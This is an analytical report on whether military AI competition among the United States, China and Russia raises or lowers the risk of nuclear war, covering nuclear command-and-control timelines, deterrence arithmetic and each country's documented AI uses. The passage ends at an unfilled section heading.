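# Does competition in military AI between the United States, China and Russia raise or lower the risk of nuclear war?

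## How could competition in military AI change the risk of nuclear war?

The United States, Russia and China have the three largest nuclear arsenals, and all three are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces. Some of that software is used in systems connected to nuclear weapons, where it helps officers detect missile launches, sort intelligence, plan operations and maintain communications. Researchers disagree about whether competition in military AI makes nuclear war more or less likely.

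One argument based on deterrence is that holding back on military AI would be dangerous. A threat to retaliate deters only if the order to retaliate would get through. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, US policy treats the deterrent as only as effective as the network that commands it. On this argument, Russia and China will grow more confident of an advantage and take more risks if they improve their command networks while the West declines to improve its own.

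The escalation claim is that competition in military AI itself raises the risk of nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes how AI could make people more likely to start a nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed, even though no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch.

People who make the deterrence claim are comparing a race with a world in which the West alone abstains, while those who make the escalation claim are usually comparing it with a world in which all three powers hold back. One can consistently think that a race is worse than shared restraint but better than one-sided restraint.

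### From a missile launch to a president's order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders to its nuclear forces. The US Department of Defense divides this work into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. American procedure is the best documented. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes it minute by minute for a Russian missile on its way to the United States. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who spent his later career arguing against keeping missiles ready for rapid launch.

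Situation monitoring begins about a minute after launch, when an infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust plume and sends the data to warning teams at several command centres. The two most important centres are NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. By minute four, the teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real. They collect the sensor data (surveillance), combine it with intelligence (correlation) and test whether it is valid, partly by voice calls to the sensor sites (warning). A commander then judges whether an attack is under way (assessment). The Department of Defense looks for two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, because an effect that causes a false reading in one will probably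 not cause one in the other.

If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president between minutes four and nine and connect whichever advisers they can reach. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time. The head of Strategic Command then has about a minute to describe the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, and to recommend a response. The president deliberates from about minute ten until minute seventeen at the latest. Military officers advise, but the president has the authority to order a launch, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing (2024).

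Staff officers do most of the planning before a crisis, when they write the list of strike options. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes an additional process for tailoring those options to events as they unfold.

Force direction carries out the president's choice. At minute seventeen the president gives the Pentagon's war room the chosen option and proves his or her identity with a code. By minute twenty the war room sends a launch order half the length of a tweet. Crews check its authentication codes and unlock the missiles by minute twenty-two. The land-based missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes, and nobody can recall them once they are in flight. Russian warheads begin to explode between minutes twenty-seven and thirty. Force management, the remaining function, is the everyday work of training crews, maintaining weapons and deploying forces that makes all the other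 steps possible.

Estimates of how long the president would have to decide differ. Blair's timeline allows up to seven minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three minutes at best. Part of the gap may come from whether the president waits for radar to confirm the attack. On Blair's timeline, radar detects the missile only between minutes ten and fifteen, so waiting for that independent confirmation could leave two minutes. Both estimates assume a missile flight of about half an hour, and Hays warns that submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons may leave only minutes in total.

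Much of the hope and the worry about AI concerns these minutes. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so give leaders more time to confer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), an account of a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, records a panellist's opposing point that delay can itself calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human channels move slowly. The two views are compatible, because processing sensor data faster lowers the risk if the president gets the time saved, but may raise it if commanders use that time to launch sooner.

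### Retaliation and the incentive to strike first

The president faces a deadline because incoming warheads might destroy US nuclear weapons and command systems before they can be used. Attacking these targets rather than cities is called counterforce, and missiles in fixed silos are obvious targets. Launch under attack means firing those missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming missiles land. Early-warning radars first made this practical by giving US leaders fifteen minutes' notice. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, traces a more robust version of the option to the warning satellites of the early 1970s. The Archive (2019) reports that the option then entered official US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. A 1975 RAND report in its collection estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes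 after a president's decision, which is roughly why minute seventeen is late on Blair's clock.

Writers use these labels inconsistently. Hays uses "launch under attack" only for a response after the first detonations and calls a response before them "launch on tactical warning". He also points out that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fire on warning, fire after the first explosions or wait out the whole attack. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* objects to the common picture of missiles about to be launched, since they fly only on a presidential order. That is a fair correction about who controls the missiles, but it does not give a president who wants to use them more time to decide.

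A state can escape that deadline if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers provide most of it because they are hard to find. The arithmetic that US planners use makes the dependence plain. The Department of Defense calculates the damage it can expect from a weapon as a product of four probabilities:

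damage expectancy = reliability × survival before launch × penetration of defences × damage on arrival

If a rival becomes able to destroy half of the launchers that would otherwise have survived, the survival term halves, and so does the retaliation the rival has to fear. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who headed the Pentagon's AI centre, regards AI that can reliably locate submarines and mobile launchers as especially destabilising for this reason. He reasons that a state that doubts its ability to retaliate has more cause to fire early in a crisis, while it still can.

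Such tracking would erode strategic stability, the condition in which no side has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build up its forces in peacetime. Even intensely hostile rivals can have this kind of stability. It depends on whether each government believes its own weapons would survive an attack, so a rumoured breakthrough in tracking could weaken it even if the technology worked badly.

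### The kinds of AI involved

"Military AI" covers kinds of software that fail in very different ways. In *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) distinguishes classification models, analytic and predictive models, generative AI, and autonomy.

A classifier labels sensor data, for example to distinguish a missile plume from sunlight on cloud or a mobile launcher from a lorry. It can raise a false alarm or miss a real object, and a setting that reduces one error generally increases the other. Missile warning has relied on older, rule-based software. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe how this software identifies a launch and passes the finding to human operators for validation. Nuclear planners have preferred it because the same input always gives the same output and engineers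 can trace the reasoning. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on examples, recognises complicated patterns better, but its reasoning is much harder to inspect. Mishra and Reiner also describe Pathfinder, a NORAD system that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture.

Predictive models can estimate which radios are likely to break down next month because they can learn from many past breakdowns. Forecasting how a nuclear-armed government will respond to a strike is harder because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so the models have no examples of one to learn from.

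Language models, which generate text, can summarise intelligence, draft plans or suggest courses of action in a headquarters. Used this way, they are a form of decision support, meaning software that informs decisions made by humans. In September 2025 Shanahan judged the models of the time too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Better models would resolve part of that objection but not another of his worries, that a model's output could pass through several staff papers and reach a leader who does not know that a machine helped produce it.

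Autonomous vehicles, such as drones and uncrewed submarines, steer themselves and in some cases choose what to do next. They can affect nuclear risk without being connected to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A drone that follows a missile submarine, or one that strikes a radar in a conventional war, can alarm nuclear commanders even if their own systems use no AI.

Whether AI is already part of NC3 depends on what one counts. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable assumed that some components contain AI. A few months earlier, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Much of this disagreement disappears if the participants were counting older automation and support tools and Shanahan was not, though Pathfinder is hard to classify this way. What the software does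 matters more than how it is labelled. The participants rated research as one of the safer uses and support for leaders' decisions as potentially extremely risky. For any particular system, CNAS also asks what role humans keep, whether the system could become a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence.

### Four routes to nuclear war

A nuclear war could begin in several ways, and a measure that makes one less likely may make another more likely. Wan (2019), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes use that follows declared doctrine, use that grows out of a conflict, unauthorised use and accidental use. Wan also notes that it is hard to divide nuclear use into intentional and accidental, because a leader who orders a strike in response to a false alarm acts both deliberately and by mistake. Sorting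 cases by what goes wrong before the weapons are used avoids this problem and gives four routes to nuclear war.

In a deliberate attack, a government that understands the situation more or less correctly decides it is better off using nuclear weapons than not. It may think it can destroy most of the other side's forces, or that it is about to lose a war in which it cannot accept defeat. The deterrence claim is mainly about such attacks and the gambles that lead governments to consider them.

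Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately takes an action without expecting the other to find it so threatening. For example, it might launch a conventional strike on a satellite that also relays warnings of nuclear attack. The speed of AI systems can leave both governments less time to notice the misunderstanding.

A false alarm could lead a state to retaliate against an attack that is not happening. AI could lower this risk if better data fusion exposed a faulty sensor, or raise it if a badly trained classifier reported a missile that did not exist.

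Unauthorised use of nuclear weapons could come from rogue officers, intruders or thieves. US safeguards include the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act independently. Most US weapons also have electronic locks that need a valid code. Hays thinks AI might strengthen the checks on who is giving an order, but corrupted software in those checks could weaken them, and automation could remove delays that engineers built in on purpose.

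The routes also reinforce one another. Officers who would dismiss a warning in a calm period are more likely to believe it when the other side has just dispersed its missiles. A government that fears losing its second-strike capability is less able to wait until a doubtful warning is confirmed or ruled out.

### Why both claims can be partly right

Competition in military AI could make crises rarer but still raise the risk of nuclear war by making each crisis more dangerous. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the three powers have 0.1 serious crises a year, or one a decade, and that each crisis has a 1% chance of going nuclear. The annual risk is 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%. Now suppose that competition makes governments warier of challenging one another and cuts the number of crises by 20%, to 0.08 a year, but that faster and less transparent systems raise the chance of a crisis going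 nuclear by 50%, to 1.5%. The annual risk rises to 0.08 × 1.5% = 0.12%.

In this example, there are fewer crises, as the deterrence camp argues, but each one is more dangerous, as the escalation camp argues. Together, these changes raise the annual risk of nuclear war by one fifth. Over fifty years, at constant rates, the chance of at least one nuclear war rises from about 4.9% to about 5.8%.

More generally, let competition cut the number of crises by a share *a* and raise the chance per crisis by a share *b*. The risk falls only if

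(1 − *a*)(1 + *b*) < 1

which is the same as *b* < *a*/(1 − *a*). A 20% cut in crises pays for a rise of up to 25% in the danger of each. A 50% cut pays for anything short of a doubling. The starting figures cancel out, so one can work out the direction of the change without knowing how likely nuclear war was to begin with. That is fortunate, because nobody does know.

Either share can also be negative. An arms race might cause more crises, and better warning might make each one safer, which would be the reverse of the example.

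The formula leaves out false alarms that happen outside a crisis. These need a separate term, which AI could raise or lower independently. The two shares may also be linked. If stronger deterrence mainly prevents minor confrontations, the remaining crises will be the more serious ones, and the average chance of nuclear war per crisis will rise even if no machine makes a mistake.

The numbers *a* and *b* can also come from different technologies. A communications network that survives attack could discourage a gamble without rushing anyone's decision, whereas software that locates submarines could make every crisis more dangerous. Each application has its own values of *a* and *b*, and a state can adopt one application without the other.

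## What have the United States, China and Russia put AI to work on?

Public evidence about these applications is fairly good for the United States, patchy for China and very thin for Russia. All three governments keep the details of their nuclear systems secret, so analysts often guess whether a missile or radar uses AI from what it would need. This section therefore grades each item by the evidence for it. *Fielded* means that armed forces or weapons laboratories already use a system, and *planned* means that a government has announced it or is developing it. *Claimed* means that a government, company or news outlet has asserted something without independent confirmation. *Inferred* means that an analyst thinks AI is probably present, or would be useful, because of the system's job.

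### The arsenals

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. The United States and Russia each have roughly 3,700 to 4,400 in their stockpiles, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* gives estimates of about 1,770 deployed warheads for the United States and 1,718 for Russia, though the Russian figure dates from 2025. China's arsenal is far smaller, at about 620 warheads, but is expanding faster than any other country's, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

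Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on missiles at high alert. Nearly all are Russian or American, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, so a false warning is probably most dangerous in those two countries.

New START, which SIPRI (2026) describes as the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. *Signal and Substance*, an analysis by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, reports that this ended the only remaining system for verifying the two arsenals. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, so the expiry changed less in practice than in law. *Russian Nuclear Forces*, from the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, reports that Russia volunteered to stay within the treaty's limits for another year, but no inspectors can check whether it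 does. Without inspections, both governments depend more on their own satellites and spies. Software for sorting satellite images is therefore more useful to them, but they have fewer ways to catch its mistakes.

### The United States: a nuclear upgrade with AI at the edges

Many parts of the American NC3 network are analogue, and Hays says the Pentagon is only now replacing them with digital equipment. Most uses of AI have to wait for this upgrade because the software needs digital data. Digital equipment also gives hackers a way into systems they could not easily reach before. The head of Strategic Command formally leads the upgrade, but Hays finds that too many responsibilities remain divided among other organisations.

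General Anthony Cotton, who then held that post, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. He saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that those systems used little AI at the time. His statement is good evidence that the command planned to use AI, but poor evidence that it had a working system.

His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told a conference in Omaha in August 2026 that the Pentagon is replacing its nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers, modernising NC3 and integrating AI at the same time (Salem, 2026, *STRATCOM*). Correll expects today's decisions to last for 50 to 70 years. AI software changes within months, so engineers will have to replace and retest it many times during the life of the hardware around it.

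At an intelligence conference in Tampa that month, Correll also said that the nation that first fully harnesses AI responsibly will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He was talking about sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command across the armed forces, not just nuclear weapons. He added that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technologies to use, because promising programmes often fail to mature and agencies do not share their data.

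Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports that Correll warned in the same speech that adversaries could use advanced AI for targeting in ways that shorten decision times and raise the risk of escalation. He therefore holds a version of both the deterrence claim and the escalation claim. In the passages that the two outlets report, though, he attributes the danger to adversaries' AI and says the advantage goes to whoever moves first. A Russian or Chinese commander could make the same argument about the United States. Correll was also arguing for faster adoption, and he offered no measurement of the advantage he described.

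Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon (War on the Rocks, 2026). Some nuclear work continues, including on using AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) networks from cyberattack, a use counted here as planned. The main effort goes into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They add that US forces used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, so those uses are counted here as fielded. For office work, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, has nearly 2 million users, according to GovCIO Media.

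In work on nuclear weapons themselves, AI is best established in the laboratories that design and maintain them. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for SIPRI, describes its use in modelling and simulation to keep the stockpile safe and reliable. She also reports OpenAI's January 2025 announcement that up to 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories would use its models, partly for work on nuclear weapons security.

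The evidence is weaker for the weapons themselves. Saalman finds no explicit mention of AI on the submarine-launched Trident missile, and the land-based Minuteman III is not programmed to learn or adapt. She finds indications that the B-52H bomber uses AI in maintenance and mission planning, and reasons that the B-2 probably does too because it needs similar capabilities. For NC3, she cites an Air Force list of systems that could use AI, including radio terminals and the conference line that connects the president to advisers, but the list does not show that any of them already do.

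### China: better warning and faster options

China publishes the principles of its nuclear policy but few details of how it commands its forces. Saalman therefore relies on a 2024 report by Wood, Stone and Corbett for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US research centre. They think that orders in a nuclear campaign would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, to the launch units. This would save time by bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns.

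They also describe a growing network of sensors, including over-the-horizon radars, warning satellites and radars for detecting low-flying cruise missiles. Saalman infers that AI would help China sift the data from such a network. She also cites a press report that China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has developed AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles. These manoeuvre in flight, so a defender cannot predict where they will land with a simple ballistic calculation. The result is the researchers' own claim, and solving a research problem is far from building a working warning system.

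Better warning matters more if China is also acquiring the ability to launch under attack, which means firing before incoming missiles land. To do that, a country would need missiles in known locations, warheads already in place and quick warning. Several developments suggest China is moving that way. SIPRI reports that China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three large silo fields by January 2026. According to Defence Industry Europe, SIPRI also thinks China may now occasionally keep a small number of warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime. A Chinese government white paper of November 2025 lists early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities its nuclear force needs.

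This is still an inference about posture. Silos also protect China's ability to retaliate, even if it never plans to launch quickly, because an attacker has to use many warheads to destroy them. In the white paper, China also repeats its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Launching under attack is compatible with that promise if the warning is real, but launching after a false alarm would break it unintentionally.

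Chinese work on surveillance is better documented, although most of it is not specifically nuclear. Contracts from 2020 show Chinese forces and state space companies ordering AI to analyze images, combine data from several sources and find objects from satellites. The contracts are good evidence of what was ordered but little evidence of whether it worked, and they are now six years old. Saalman also reports that the Jilin-1 satellite identified small objects with 95% precision. If "precision" has its technical meaning, 95% of the objects the software flagged were genuine, but the figure doesn't measure how many it missed.

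She also reports that an AI-equipped satellite tracked the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in May 2022, and that images of an American naval base from the Taijing-4 03 radar satellite emerged in May 2024. The article she cites for both reports was published in April 2022, before either date, so it is safer to treat both as claims than as established facts.

According to press reports, the People's Liberation Army also uses DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for non-combat support. Chinese military researchers have tested an experimental system with two commercial chatbots to teach it about unpredictable human opponents. None of these reports connects such models to nuclear command.

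### What Chinese specialists fear

Chinese researchers who write about AI and nuclear weapons are more worried than the list of projects might suggest. Saalman summarises a 2018 Tsinghua University report in which Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argue that AI could cause trouble just by weakening belief in China's ability to retaliate, even if it could not find every Chinese missile. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers had increased concern in both China and Russia. They feared that a government whose ability to retaliate was in doubt might feel pressure to strike first, which Shanahan also describes, or might build more dangerous weapons. The resulting race, they feared, could push states into deploying unsafe AI.

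They suggested that a defender could respond by attacking the other side's sensors, deceiving its software or hiding its own missiles better. They also saw that these defences could make matters worse by leading to accidental escalation and misjudgement.

Another Chinese author, Lu Chuanying, worried in 2025 that leaders would not be able to see how an AI system in nuclear control reached its conclusions, and might doubt it in an emergency. Some Chinese authors are more hopeful. Chen and Zhu thought better reconnaissance could give more credible information to governments that do not trust each other, and Zhang Dongdong argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and help check compliance with arms control agreements.

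It is unclear how far these papers reflect official thinking. Academics wrote most of them, and Saalman notes that they draw heavily on Western writing and American programmes. Some of the fear may therefore come from the American debate. The fear would still matter if Chinese planners share it, because they would be reacting to what they think American AI can do.

American specialists have the same fear about their own forces. In a 2024 report for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Christenson suggested that the United States look into missiles on mobile launchers because AI and better sensors might expose its submarines. Researchers in both countries have discussed new nuclear precautions against such surveillance, though neither country has shown that the surveillance works.

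### Russia: autonomy without much evidence of AI

Russia is in the late stages of a decades-long programme to replace its Soviet-era nuclear weapons. The programme faces significant problems that will delay it further, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). On 12 May 2026 Russia announced a successful flight of Sarmat, its new heavy intercontinental missile, which it had intended to introduce in 2018. The last known success before that was in April 2022. The delays came from manufacturing problems and failed tests, which better AI in the command system would not solve.

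Solid public evidence of AI in Russian nuclear command or early warning is hard to find. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that he saw no sign of any nuclear state, which would include Russia, intending to put AI directly into NC3. Perimeter, a Soviet-built automated system for passing on launch orders if the leadership is dead, predates modern AI, so its existence does not show that Russia now uses machine learning for this purpose. The lack of evidence does not show restraint either, since Russia would have good reasons to hide such work.

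Poseidon and Burevestnik often appear in discussions of Russian autonomous weapons. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a nuclear engine that would give it a very long range. President Putin unveiled both in 2018, along with Sarmat and other new weapons, and presented them as a way to get past American missile defences.

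Poseidon would have to navigate autonomously for days because radio waves barely penetrate deep water. But it could do this with gyroscopes, stored maps and fixed rules, much as older missiles and torpedoes do. Burevestnik could follow a planned route in the same way. A long journey without a human operator is evidence that a weapon can navigate autonomously, but it is almost no evidence that the weapon can learn, recognise targets or change its mission. Those abilities would matter far more for nuclear risk because they would let the weapon do something its commanders had not chosen.

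Both weapons may also be further from service than Russian announcements imply. Grey Dynamics finds repeated test failures and unverified claims, and judges that Russia's most exotic systems are years from being credibly operational. The American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, also refers to "multiple failed tests of new systems". On this evidence, the weapons themselves rest on Russian claims, their autonomous navigation is an inference, and any more advanced use of AI in them is speculation. They can still serve as propaganda, because they may worry American planners before they work reliably.

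### Does anyone lead?

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a country-by-country survey by Boulanin and colleagues for SIPRI, covers all three countries but dates from June 2020. Saalman's newer survey covers China, India and the United States, but not Russia. She concludes that the United States provides the most extensive official coverage of the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, "with China trailing a distant second". This ranks how much the governments publish and doesn't measure how much AI they use or how well it works.

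Saalman argues that technical, media and industry reports allow a fairer comparison than official doctrine, because they exist for all the countries she studies. These reports fill some of the gaps, but a trade magazine may just repeat what a manufacturer told it, and many of her entries describe what AI "would" or "could" add to a weapon. She also defines nuclear-related systems broadly, including the F-22 fighter, which she calls technically nuclear-capable although the US Air Force gives it no nuclear role.

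Sorting the evidence by use gives a better picture than a single ranking:

| Use | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and upkeep of weapons | Fielded: simulation and care of the stockpile | Inferred: the main warhead institute publishes AI research with possible weapons uses | Little public evidence |
| Early warning | Fielded: Pathfinder merges sensor data, though it is unclear how much of it counts as AI | Claimed: prediction of glide-vehicle paths. Inferred: merging of radar and satellite data | Little public evidence |
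| Command links and advice to leaders | Planned: protection of networks. Inferred: radios and conference lines | Inferred: faster analysis for commanders | Little public evidence of AI, as distinct from older automation |
| Delivery systems | Inferred: maintenance and planning for bombers | Inferred: missile guidance and decision aids on bombers | Inferred: autonomous navigation |

The United States has the strongest documented position in the first row. For every country, the evidence gets weaker as the software gets closer to the decision to launch. Governments may have been cautious about those uses, or they may hide them more carefully, and public sources are not enough to tell which.

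A general lead in AI would not guarantee a lead in using it for nuclear command either. A country with the best language models may still have old radios, agencies that do not share data and rules that keep new software out of nuclear systems. Correll's complaints about stalled programmes concern this gap between having a technology and using it. A country with weaker AI could in principle install it in nuclear command sooner by testing it less, but it would be odd to call that a lead.

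Judging which country is ahead would require knowing how often each country's warning software raises a false alarm, how many attacks it misses in tests, how much time it saves and whether officers can tell when it is wrong. Governments do not publish this information, and their rivals cannot easily find it out. A Chinese planner who reads an American list of possible uses for AI therefore has to guess which uses are real, and may well prepare for all of them.

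## Would Western restraint make Russia and China bolder?

The case for putting more AI into American nuclear command depends heavily on what Russia and China would do if the United States held back. Adam Lowther, of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, made that case in a 2024 War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They wrote that in the five years since they first made their proposal, China had begun an unprecedented expansion of its arsenal, and Russia had invaded Ukraine, made repeated nuclear threats and suspended its participation in New START. North Korea was building up too. The United States, they wrote, had neither added a weapon to its stockpile nor fielded a new delivery vehicle in that time.

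They concluded that the US arsenal and nuclear command network (NC3) had fallen further behind Russia's and China's. In their view, the widening gap gives both countries more power to make the United States back down from opposing their aggression. They also think that newer and more numerous weapons leave less time to detect an attack, choose a response and send orders. The president would also face the decision without practice, because presidents do not take part in the military's regular nuclear exercises. They propose a network in which AI speeds up every step and which the president could set to retaliate automatically.

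General Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, made a narrower case the same year. He told an intelligence conference that growing threats, large amounts of sensor data and cybersecurity worries made AI necessary, according to TechSpot (2024). He wanted it to give leaders more "decision space" and to "maintain our edge over our adversaries", with a human still making the decision. He also asked for research into how errors might cascade from one AI model to another, and into AI that affects nuclear decisions indirectly. In August 2024 he had told reporters that his command had no plans for automated launch, according to The Washington Times (2024).

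Sarah Mineiro, a space policy specialist who once worked at the Pentagon, argued for integrating AI into NC3 in *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. She would allow it almost everywhere except in the authority to release weapons. Her main argument was that software that classifies a threat and works out its flight path sooner leaves the president more of the half-hour before a missile lands to decide. She added that AI could improve modelling, war games and exercises. Unlike Lowther and McGiffin's case, most of hers does not depend on how rivals react.

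Western restraint would make Russia and China bolder only if four things were true. Abstaining from AI would have to leave American nuclear command noticeably worse than theirs. Leaders in Moscow and Beijing would have to see the difference and believe that it matters in a nuclear crisis. That belief would then have to lead them to run risks they would otherwise avoid. If each condition had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%.

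### Would restraint leave a real gap?

Most of the evidence Lowther and McGiffin offer concerns a gap in warheads and delivery systems, which restraint on AI didn't cause and adopting AI would not close. They may also overstate the gap when they write that the combined arsenal of Russia, China and North Korea "dwarfs" that of the democracies. On the estimates given earlier, Russia's deployed warheads and China's entire stockpile together exceed the American deployed total by roughly a third. The claim holds up better for short-range weapons, of which Russia has long had many more.

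They provide much less evidence about command networks. They say that Russia and China are fortifying theirs but don't compare how well the three countries' networks would work under attack. The limited public evidence on AI shows no Russian or Chinese lead. Both countries could be hiding better systems, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that they are ahead.

The effect of restraint also depends on which uses of AI the United States gives up. At the CSIS debate, Mineiro said that the software that processes images and signals for missile warning already uses AI. Washington could keep this software, replace ageing analogue equipment and ban language models from advising the president. That would restrict the uses that worry people most and still fix the network's best-known weakness. Building new radios, satellites and cables depends much more on money and competent management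 than on machine learning, so if those projects run late, restraint will have little to do with the resulting gap.

The most plausible way restraint could make American command worse is probably by weakening its network defences. Christopher Ford, who oversaw arms control policy at the State Department in 2020, thinks AI may make cyberattacks on nuclear command more feasible. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford 2026), he also expects defenders to use AI to detect such attacks. A government that refused to do so might miss intrusions that its rivals could detect in their own networks. This is a reason to use AI for network defence in particular.

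Adopting AI could also put the United States at a disadvantage. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, argued against Mineiro that a system might look reliable in peacetime, so that operators learned to trust it, and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. If Russia or China fielded such a system while the United States waited, the United States could have the more dependable network.

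### Would Moscow and Beijing see it?

*The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan, 2022) finds that governments often have inaccurate or incomplete information about the size, make-up and arrangement of one another's nuclear forces. They are unlikely to be better informed about one another's classified computer networks, because they can count missile silos from space but can't count the errors in warning software.

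Governments would probably judge each other's military AI from budgets, speeches and published doctrine. American generals mostly say in speeches that they are adopting AI or want to adopt it faster. Saalman's survey showed that Chinese specialists who study American programmes have come away fearing that American AI is too good. Beijing gives foreigners less information. According to The Washington Times, Chinese officials say that even discussing such systems with the United States would weaken deterrence. So a gap could exist for years without either side measuring it, and each could believe that the other was ahead.

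The American restraint most visible to rivals is the policy that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons. In August 2024 Cotton could contrast this policy with those of China and Russia, which had accepted no such limit. Three months later, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader who saw this rule as a handicap would know that China had publicly accepted it too.

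Governments also see gaps that do not exist. In the 1970s some American experts and politicians argued that new Soviet missiles were opening a "window of vulnerability", in which Moscow could destroy America's land-based missiles in a first strike. In 1976 Team B, a panel set up to give a second opinion on intelligence about the Soviet Union, took a similar view. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, re-examined the episode in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). He judges that even if the Soviet Union had been able to carry out such an attack, it probably could not have used that ability for political gain, because the outcome would have been too uncertain and the United States would have had too much left to retaliate with.

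If leaders in Moscow or Beijing become bolder when they think the United States is weak, American warnings about falling behind add to the danger by helping to convince them that it is. The loudest of these warnings come from Americans who want a larger budget or a new system, and Russian and Chinese analysts can read them.

### Would it matter to retaliation?

The main objection to this argument is that American submarines make retaliation almost certain. According to Ford, the Soviet Union tried hard to find American missile submarines on patrol and failed, and neither Russia nor China has managed it since. No matter how slowly the United States detected an attack, the attacker would have to expect devastating retaliation from those submarines. Better tracking technology could expose them, but using AI in American nuclear command would do little to keep them hidden.

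Defenders of enhancement answer that a hidden submarine deters only if its crew can receive an order to fire. Let *q* be the probability that the order gets through after an attack, *D* the damage that retaliation would do and *G* what the attacker hopes to gain, measured on the same scale. An attacker who simply weighed costs against benefits would attack only if

*q* × *D* < *G*, which is the same as *q* < *G*/*D*

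If the attacker's gain is worth 2% of the damage from retaliation, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 2%. A command network that deteriorated from a 99% chance of retaliating to 90% would still easily deter this attacker. On this calculation, small differences in the quality of command would hardly ever decide whether someone deliberately starts a nuclear war.

The calculation is too reassuring in one respect, because a communications failure can disable every submarine at once. If an attack has an even chance of destroying each of ten submarines, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is 1 in 1,024. If all ten survive but depend on a single communications link that has an even chance of surviving, the chance of no retaliation is 50%. On average, five submarines retaliate in both cases, but a desperate or reckless leader may find the second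 gamble much more attractive.

Extra communications links quickly reduce the danger. If each link had a 50% chance of failing independently, three would all fail 12.5% of the time, and ten would all fail about 0.1% of the time. A flaw in shared software would undo this benefit, because the links would no longer be independent. Mineiro described a "thin line" within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a layer of communications that has to keep working through both the first strike and the response. Improving that layer directly affects whether an attacker could hope to escape retaliation.

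American officials evidently believed in the early 1980s that doubts about whether orders would arrive could influence Moscow. Ford recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a special unit in 1982 and 1983, partly to explore jamming Soviet communications networks and feeding false signals into them, as part of a strategy against Soviet missile submarines. One participant later recalled an opportunity to affect Soviet "confidence in the network for deterrence purposes". Russian and Chinese planners could reasonably think that such doubts would influence Washington too.

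### Which improvements does the argument support?

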